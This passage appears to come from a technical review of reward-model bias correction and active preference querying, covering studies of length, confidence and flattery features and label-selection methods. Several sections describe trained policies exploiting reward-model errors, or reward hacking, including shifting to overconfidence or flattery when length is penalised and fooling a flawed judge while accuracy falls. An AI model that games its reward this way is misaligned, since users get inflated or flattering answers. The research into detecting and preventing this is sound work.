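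Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. The largest gain came on a test built from comparisons where style conflicts with people's preferences. Weakening any style feature tends to help there, so the test does not measure any accuracy lost where style and quality go together. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against an edited reward model, verbosity and flattery fell, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers' quality to be about the same.

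*RewardExplainer* uses the biases it finds to build training data. It leaves the preferred answer in a human comparison unchanged and rewrites the rejected one to add the suspected bias, such as needless jargon. Training on these pairs made the reward model less likely to prefer an answer for its jargon and improved its scores on bias tests.

Because the added jargon always appears in the rejected answer, the reward model can also learn to penalise jargon where it is appropriate. Crome's neutral pairs avoid this risk because they are labelled as ties.

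### Subtracting one feature from the reward

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examine what a policy does after engineers correct a reward model in this way. They define a single-axis mitigation as any change that reduces the reward's estimated reliance on one feature. In its standard form, it replaces the learned reward r with

r − g_i φ_i,

where φ_i is the value of feature i and g_i is the reward's estimated reliance on it. To estimate the reliances, engineers score a set of test answers and find the weighted sum of features that comes closest to those scores in squared error. The weight on feature i is g_i.

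On the same test answers, the corrected reward has zero reliance on feature i and unchanged reliance on every other feature in the list. This follows from the algebra, so a check of feature i on these answers will always pass.

The estimated reliance on a feature can be wrong for the optimised policy's answers because real reward models are not linear. Suppose the score includes the square of the difference between an answer's length and the average length. If the test answers are spread symmetrically around the average, the best straight-line fit to this term is flat, so the estimated reliance on length is zero and the correction does nothing. But for answers three units longer than average, the score rises by about six points per unit of length, which a policy can exploit.

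The choice of test answers can reverse the direction of the correction. In a simulation with a squared term, Lamparth and colleagues estimated a reliance of 1.0 from test answers centred on the average, and the correction lowered the true reward. With test answers centred 1.5 standard deviations below the average, the estimate was −1.4, and the correction raised the true reward.

### An example with two features

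A correct estimate does not settle the matter either, because features can be correlated in the policy's own answers. Suppose a reward model scores answers as

r = 2 × length + 1 × confidence,

with both features in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The true reward depends on neither. Longer answers from this policy tend to contain more hedging, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.6.

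If reinforcement learning penalises moving away from the starting policy with strength β, each answer's probability at the optimum is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). If the features are normally distributed with correlation ρ and the reward weights are w₁ for length and w₂ for confidence, the averages shift by

length: (w₁ + ρw₂)/β
confidence: (ρw₁ + w₂)/β.

The table gives these shifts for β = 1, along with those for a starting policy whose longer answers are more confident.

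| Reward | Length, ρ = −0.6 | Confidence, ρ = −0.6 | Length, ρ = 0.6 | Confidence, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × length + confidence | +1.4 | −0.2 | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| Confidence only | −0.6 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.0 |

With ρ = −0.6, the original reward produces long answers that are slightly less confident than before. After the correction, the policy writes short, confident ones. The original reward already favoured confidence, but its larger reward for length favoured answers with more hedging. With ρ = 0.6, the same correction lowers both length and confidence. Test data cannot distinguish the two cases, because in both the estimated reliances on length and confidence are 2 and 1 before the correction and 0 and 1 after it.

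The effect on accuracy also depends on the starting policy. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.3 in that policy's answers, removing the length term lowers average accuracy by 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 standard deviations. With a correlation of −0.3, accuracy rises by the same amount.

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to the true reward and to the other spurious features:

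| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | success | contaminated success |
| Stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

Their definition counts a change in either direction, so the fall in confidence from 2.2 to 1.0 in the example counts as a change in another spurious feature, though most engineers would welcome it.

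Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too large, in which case a weaker one should improve the true reward. It can also happen because the feature carries real information about quality, in which case a weaker correction only does less damage. Engineers can find out which by trying several strengths and measuring the true reward at each.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

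Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot with 3 billion parameters, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. During 600 steps of reinforcement learning, they subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens (word fragments) the chatbot wrote. They ran four random seeds for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
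| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than an incorrect one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so an engineer who checked only that and answer length would have judged the penalty a success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both to change.

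The evidence that optimisation moved from length to confidence is weaker. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter answers leave less room to work through a question, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

The experimenters also chose λ by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the same reward model gave lower scores to padded maths solutions, so the penalty may have been far larger than any bias towards length. If so, the results reflect overcorrection as well as substitution.

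In a separate study, Lamparth and colleagues looked for correlations that could cause substitution. They collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. Flattery did not change significantly in the reinforcement learning experiment, although this correlation suggests that a length penalty would encourage it. A correlation between two features is therefore not enough to predict whether a policy will substitute one for the other.

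### What scores on test data cannot show

The main theorem of Lamparth and colleagues generalises the two-feature example. It keeps the true reward, the learned reward, the correction, the test data and β fixed, and changes only the starting policy. Four starting policies then lead to four different outcomes. Every score computed from the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test answer.

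The proof uses three normally distributed features, which one can think of as length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy, the learned reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. With β = 1, and 0.1 as one possible value for a small correlation in the third row, the changes are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
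|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

These correlations are those in the starting policy's answers. In the test data, the three features are uncorrelated throughout.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common, so test scores could still predict the outcome fairly well for most starting policies. It also relies on test answers that differ from the starting policy's. If engineers draw the test answers from the starting policy and know β, they can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

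Test scores based only on rankings also miss changes in the reward's scale. Subtracting a feature usually changes the scale, and doubling the scale has the same effect on training as halving β.

Engineers can identify the outcome of a correction if they also have data from the policies trained before and after it. They need the average change in the true reward and in every other spurious feature. The proof is short because these changes define the categories. They are hard to measure because, for open-ended answers, researchers must use substitutes for the true reward, such as trivia accuracy.

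The classification also assumes a complete list of features, already sorted into spurious and causal. Comparisons alone cannot provide this sorted list, because they only partly determine the true reward. No listed feature may be redundant in the test data, so the list cannot include features that always change together. For nearly every answer, there must be another that differs in only one listed feature. This is sometimes impossible. A very short answer, for example, has room for only a few exclamation marks. Finally, the method compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on half its answers and underconfident on the rest.

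### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that the reported evidence did not establish success, by their definition, for any of them. With five methods, the true reward, or a stand-in for it, fell in at least one setting. Researchers reported that 12 others improved the trained policy, but they measured too few of the other spurious features. For the remaining 13, they did not measure the true reward on a policy's answers. They did not measure how confidence changed in the policy's answers for any of the 30 methods. Other spurious features could therefore have taken the place of the corrected ones unnoticed, but the survey does not show how often this happened.

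The researchers also retested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length in five reward models fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer models tended to give shorter answers higher scores after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On maths problems, one model's accuracy at picking the best answer fell by 3.6 points.

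The two measures give different results because the overall correlation includes variation between prompts. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, and a reward model may give higher scores on some prompts regardless of length. Neither kind of variation affects which answer to a given prompt scores highest.

Lamparth and colleagues propose four checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

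1. Use the corrected reward to pick the best of several answers, or in a short run of reinforcement learning, and measure the true reward of the results.
2. Measure the other spurious features in those results, including at least length, confidence and flattery.
3. Report the scale of the reward before and after the correction.
4. Repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting policies, and estimate reliance from differences between answers to the same prompt.

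Existing results for Crome, CausalRM and nulling partly address the first check. The second would add the most information, because accuracy and win rate can improve under both success and contaminated success. It also takes little extra work, since engineers can measure answers they have already generated. But it covers only the features someone thought to measure, and a policy may have moved to a different one.

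## Choosing comparisons that separate rival rewards

In the earlier example of one causal feature and nine companions that always move with it, no number of ordinary comparisons could narrow down the 1,023 compatible rewards. Suppose someone builds two items, one with only the causal feature and one with only the nine companions, and asks a person to choose. Only the reward that uses the causal feature alone ranks the first item strictly higher. Nine rewards, which combine the causal feature with one companion, score the items equally, and the other 1,013 rank the second item higher. If the person strictly prefers the first item, that one answer rules out the other 1,022 rewards.

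Active querying means choosing comparisons so that each answer gives the learner as much information as possible. It can separate rival rewards only if someone can make the items those comparisons require, the person comparing them answers reliably, and the learner is considering the right rivals.

Items that separate two features are easy to make in a driving simulator, which can put a dog on the road without a person. They are harder to make in text, where an answer can hardly be helpful without also being relevant. Many methods select items from a fixed pool, so they cannot separate features that vary together throughout it.

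The number of answers needed depends on how reliably the person answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person whose reward favours the first item by one point picks it 73% of the time, while a reward that scores the items equally predicts 50%. Telling these two rewards apart with odds of 100 to 1 takes about 42 answers on average.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because whoever built the deciding comparison already suspected which feature was causal. A learner that considers all 1,023 rewards equally likely would give the deciding answer a probability of only 1 in 1,023. The learner does better by comparing an item that has one feature with an item that has none. A strict preference shows that the reward includes the feature, and indifference shows that it does not. Each answer rules out about half the rewards, so ten reliable answers identify the right one. If the learner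 can assume that only one feature matters, it can start by comparing an item that has five of the features with an item that has the other five. By continuing to split the remaining features, it finds the causal one in at most four answers. Doubling the number of features then adds only one comparison.

### Information gain

The standard way to rank possible questions is information gain, which Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use for robot tasks. The learner keeps a set of candidate rewards, each of which predicts a probability p that the person will choose item A. The entropy of a prediction, in bits, is

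H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy of a prediction about which of two options a person will prefer, measured in bits, is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely. The information gain of a comparison is the entropy of the candidate rewards' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about the answer, and the second measures how much of that uncertainty would remain if the learner knew the true reward.

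| Candidates' predictions for A | Entropy of average prediction | Average entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Half say 95%, half say 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All say 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One says 95%, nine say 5% | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

In the ten-feature example, all the compatible rewards make the same prediction about any ordinary comparison, so an ordinary comparison has zero information gain. The last row shows the deciding comparison when the candidates are the ten rewards that each use a single feature. It yields less than half as much information as a comparison of five features against five.

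A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the comparison whose average prediction is closest to 50%. It treats the second and third rows the same, so it may collect labels on questions that people answer at random.

### Fewer labels or fewer rivals

Research on active querying often merges two aims: reaching the same accuracy on test comparisons with fewer labels, and eliminating rival rewards. In the ten-feature example, all 1,023 rewards already rank every ordinary test comparison correctly, so the first aim is met before anyone asks a question, even though all 1,023 remain candidates.

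Information gain can serve either aim. It is positive for any comparison on which the candidate rewards predict different answers, so its effect depends on which candidates the learner considers and which comparisons it can ask about.

### Keeping track of many weights

To compute information gain, the learner needs a belief over the reward model's weights. It draws candidates from this belief and updates it after each answer, which takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. The belief is often a normal distribution, whose covariance matrix has one entry for each pair of weights. A network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,400 weights, so the matrix has about 29 million entries.

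Zhou and Biyik reduce the problem with subspace inference. They first train the network normally on a small set of labelled comparisons and record how its weights change. They then find 200 directions that capture most of the movement and let the weights vary only along those directions, which shrinks the covariance matrix to 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief by treating the Bradley-Terry curve as a straight line near the current estimate. To choose the next question, the method draws 100 candidate rewards from the belief, computes the information gain of the available comparisons and selects the one with the highest gain.

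The tests covered 12 simulated tasks, including walking, pen twirling and maze navigation. Each task had 60 questions, with simulated answers that included Bradley-Terry noise. Averaged over the tasks, the method predicted held-out answers at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty. It also trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods.

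The advantage did not carry over to policies. Policies trained on rewards from the active methods all performed about equally, on par with or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. This was also a weak test for rival rewards. The reward models only scored recorded behaviour and the policies learned from those recordings, so the policies had little opportunity to exploit reward errors outside the recordings.

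The subspace can also exclude the rival rewards that matter. If ten features always move together, training a linear reward from equal starting weights changes all ten weights by the same amount. The recorded weight changes then lie along a single direction, and every candidate in it gives the causal feature the same weight as its companions. Choosing the directions at random would avoid this. In an ablation on one task, random directions matched or beat the learned ones once the number of directions was large enough.

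The method also assumes that all the preferences come from one person, and neither it nor the alternatives predicted crowd-sourced human labels well. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models as large as those used with language models.

### Guarantees that depend on the problem

Some problems need far fewer labels than the worst case. Zhao and Jun (2026) exploit this for linear rewards in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They aim to rank every pair in a fixed pool correctly, so the learner only needs to know which option in each pair has the higher score, not the exact gap.

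For each pair, the learner computes a confidence interval for the score gap. If the estimated gap is 2 and the margin of error is 1.5, the interval is wide but entirely above zero, so the order is settled. If the estimate is 0.1 and the margin is 0.4, the interval is narrower but includes zero. Methods that target the widest interval would ask about the first pair. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

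margin of error − |estimated gap|,

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

Suppose there are d pairs, each depending on its own weight, and every weight is 1 except one, which is ε. Spreading questions evenly takes about d/ε² labels, because every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs. The greedy rule takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, even spreading takes 10,000 labels and the greedy rule takes 200.

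Zhao and Jun also prove a general guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm. If the true gaps are bounded, its main term is within constant and logarithmic factors of the lower limit for any reliable method. But the guarantee also requires a warm-up phase that grows with the square of the number of features. With 2,048 features, the formula requires more than five billion labels for the warm-up alone. The greedy rule needs no warm-up, and the practical version of the elaborate algorithm they tested used only five warm-up labels per feature.

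Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human comparisons of chatbot answers, using a frozen language model with a trainable linear output layer. Over 50 runs, the rule gave higher accuracy on held-out comparisons than random selection and four other rules. Reward models trained on the comparisons it selected also tended to pick better answers from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. They leave open how the choice of comparisons affects a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

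Their definition of success counts any two rewards that rank every pair in the pool correctly as equally good, even if they disagree on pairs outside it. The lower-limit result also does not cover pools in which some features always vary together.

### Selecting pairs with large gaps

The greedy rule favours close calls, but other methods save labels by favouring pairs in which one answer is predicted to be clearly better. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt. They used an ensemble to predict each answer's score and uncertainty, then selected one pair per prompt. A language-model judge labelled the pair, and they retrained the ensemble on the growing dataset.

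They compared selection rules by using each finished dataset both to train a new reward model and to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in points on a 100-point scale.

| How the pair was selected | Fine-tuned model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
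|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which answer wins (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Best answer under one draw from the belief, worst under another (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than 60,000 chosen at random. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 selected comparisons to match the full dataset. The savings are in labels, not computing time, and the experiments generated and scored all the candidate answers in advance. The labels also came from a language model, so the savings might differ with human labellers.

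Selecting for uncertainty alone did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. For reward models, it beat random selection by 1.9 points, just below the two points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. They argue that pairs of answers with a large gap in quality give cleaner labels than pairs of similarly good answers.

However, large gaps are unlikely to eliminate many rivals. If a strong model's answer is more accurate, clearer and better organised than a weak model's, rewards based on any of these qualities will predict the same choice. In the extreme case of DeltaQwen, a reward for the larger model's writing style would fit every comparison, which may partly explain why DeltaQwen did well for fine-tuning but poorly for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of diversity in the data.

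Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs. They use a reward model to predict the preference between each pair of sampled answers, and favour prompts where these predictions vary most. They prove that in DPO, a prompt whose predictions barely vary can change the policy only slightly. With human labels, training on the top 10% of prompts gave better results than training on all of them. This is good evidence that the method can save labels, but it uses only one reward model's predictions, so it does not measure disagreement between rival rewards.

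### Allowing for a judge's biases

Language-model judges are cheaper than human judges, but their biases introduce more rival objectives. If a judge favours long answers, its choices may reflect helpfulness, length or both. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose comparisons that make these explanations easier to separate in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*.

They model the judge's log-odds of preferring an answer as the gap in human reward plus a bias term. In the simplest case, with one reward feature and one bias feature, the share of the judge's information that is really about human preferences is

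1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the two features across the selected comparisons. If helpfulness and length have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the information remains. At a correlation of 1, nothing remains. The method therefore favours comparisons in which helpfulness and length vary separately, and combines the judge's labels with some from people.

The judge's errors may cancel out in a random sample but not in the comparisons that an active method selects, so checking the judge against human labels beforehand is not enough.

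The method also weights errors in the reward by their effect on the policy. An error about a feature matters little if the policy's possible answers to a prompt hardly differ in that feature. This weighting brings the method closer to eliminating the rival rewards that matter under optimisation.

Du and colleagues tested it on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They used 17 judges and 15 combinations of human and judge labels, and estimated the policy's regret using a reward fitted to separate human data.

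| How the comparisons were selected | Estimated regret (× 10⁻³) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Least certain answer | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Policy-weighted, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Policy-weighted, allowing for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Allowing for bias when selecting comparisons reduced regret by 29.1%. Compared with random selection, the full method reduced regret by 59% but raised accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would have seen almost no benefit. Selecting the least certain answers left the reward worse than it was before any new labels were added.

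The experiment used only two reward features and two bias features for each judge, compressed from a language model's internal representation, so it is weak evidence about high dimensions. The "true" reward was also an estimate. The method requires a description of the judge's biases, which came from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels. In a simulation with too little of this earlier data, ignoring the bias when selecting comparisons gave lower regret than accounting for it.

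### When selection is no better than random

The best-known negative result comes from Gleave and Irving (2022), *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned ensembles of a 417-million-parameter language model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step, the learner drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one to have labelled, up to a total of 4,096. They tried uncertainty sampling, selecting the comparison on which the ensemble's predictions varied most, and selecting according to a randomly chosen member. None of these methods produced significantly more accurate models than random selection, either on Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles outside the training data.

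To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full dataset, which gave them the exact probability of each answer. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that shared pretraining limits the diversity of reward models. Formulas from Afrin and Shihab show why this hurts selection. Suppose five reward models have errors with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the expected variance of the scores around their mean is 0.8, and the variance of the mean's error is 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the first figure falls to 0.08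 and the second rises to 0.92. Selecting comparisons by disagreement therefore favours those where averaging already works over those where the whole ensemble is wrong.

Other explanations concern the task. People's choices between summaries were often close to random, which particularly hurts uncertainty sampling. The learner could also choose only from existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving note that newly generated pairs might have been more informative. In an earlier study, where the networks did not share pretraining, similar ensemble methods had worked in about three quarters of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

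The choice of starting model may also have contributed. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the model's size and starting point matter most. Most earlier studies started from general language models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that they would have done better with models already tuned to score answers. It measured the quality of the estimates but did not test whether they led to better questions.

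Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a more recent negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy generates the answers to be compared. Their active method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap. It had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

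This seems to conflict with ActiveUltraFeedback, where large gaps worked well. The results likely differ because responses from 30 different models vary much more in quality than repeated samples from one policy.

Active selection did help in one unstable setting. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless with a DeBERTa reward model as judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 12.4 points with random selection but only 0.4 with active selection. Some of the random runs collapsed, but none of the active runs did. In other runs against DeBERTa, the judge scored policies above the starting model in over 90% of comparisons, even though they lost more than ten points on the benchmarks. Choosing different comparisons cannot reliably prevent this, because the same flawed judge labels them all.

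Later work shows that active querying can beat random selection for language models, but this does not overturn Gleave and Irving's specific finding. The successful methods chose comparisons based on unresolved rankings, large gaps or effects on the policy. Rules based on uncertainty alone gave weak or negative results in experiments by Melikidze and colleagues and by Du and colleagues.

### Which aim the experiments tested

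Most of these experiments tested whether selection saves labels, and few could have detected whether it eliminated rivals.

| Experiment | Main measure | Aim tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Biyik | Predictions of held-out answers | Fewer labels |
| Zhao and Jun | Accuracy on held-out comparisons, best of eight answers | Fewer labels, with a mild test of optimisation |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Benchmarks for reward models and fine-tuned models | Fewer labels |
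| Guo and colleagues | Benchmarks for fine-tuned models | Fewer labels |
| Du and colleagues | Estimated policy regret | Fewer harmful errors under optimisation, with two reward features |
| Gleave and Irving | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Fewer labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Judge's preferences and general benchmarks | Fewer labels, with a partial check for exploitation |

The negative results and the label savings are therefore both weak evidence about whether active querying can eliminate rival rewards. A direct test would train reward models on equal numbers of random and selected comparisons, optimise a new policy against each, and measure the true reward. Reacher would suit this test because a simulator can generate a fast-spinning arm and a slow one for a labeller to compare. Tien and colleagues tried something close to this, without success, when they repeatedly labelled the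 policy's own behaviour, but they labelled whatever the policy produced instead of choosing comparisons on which rival rewards disagreed.
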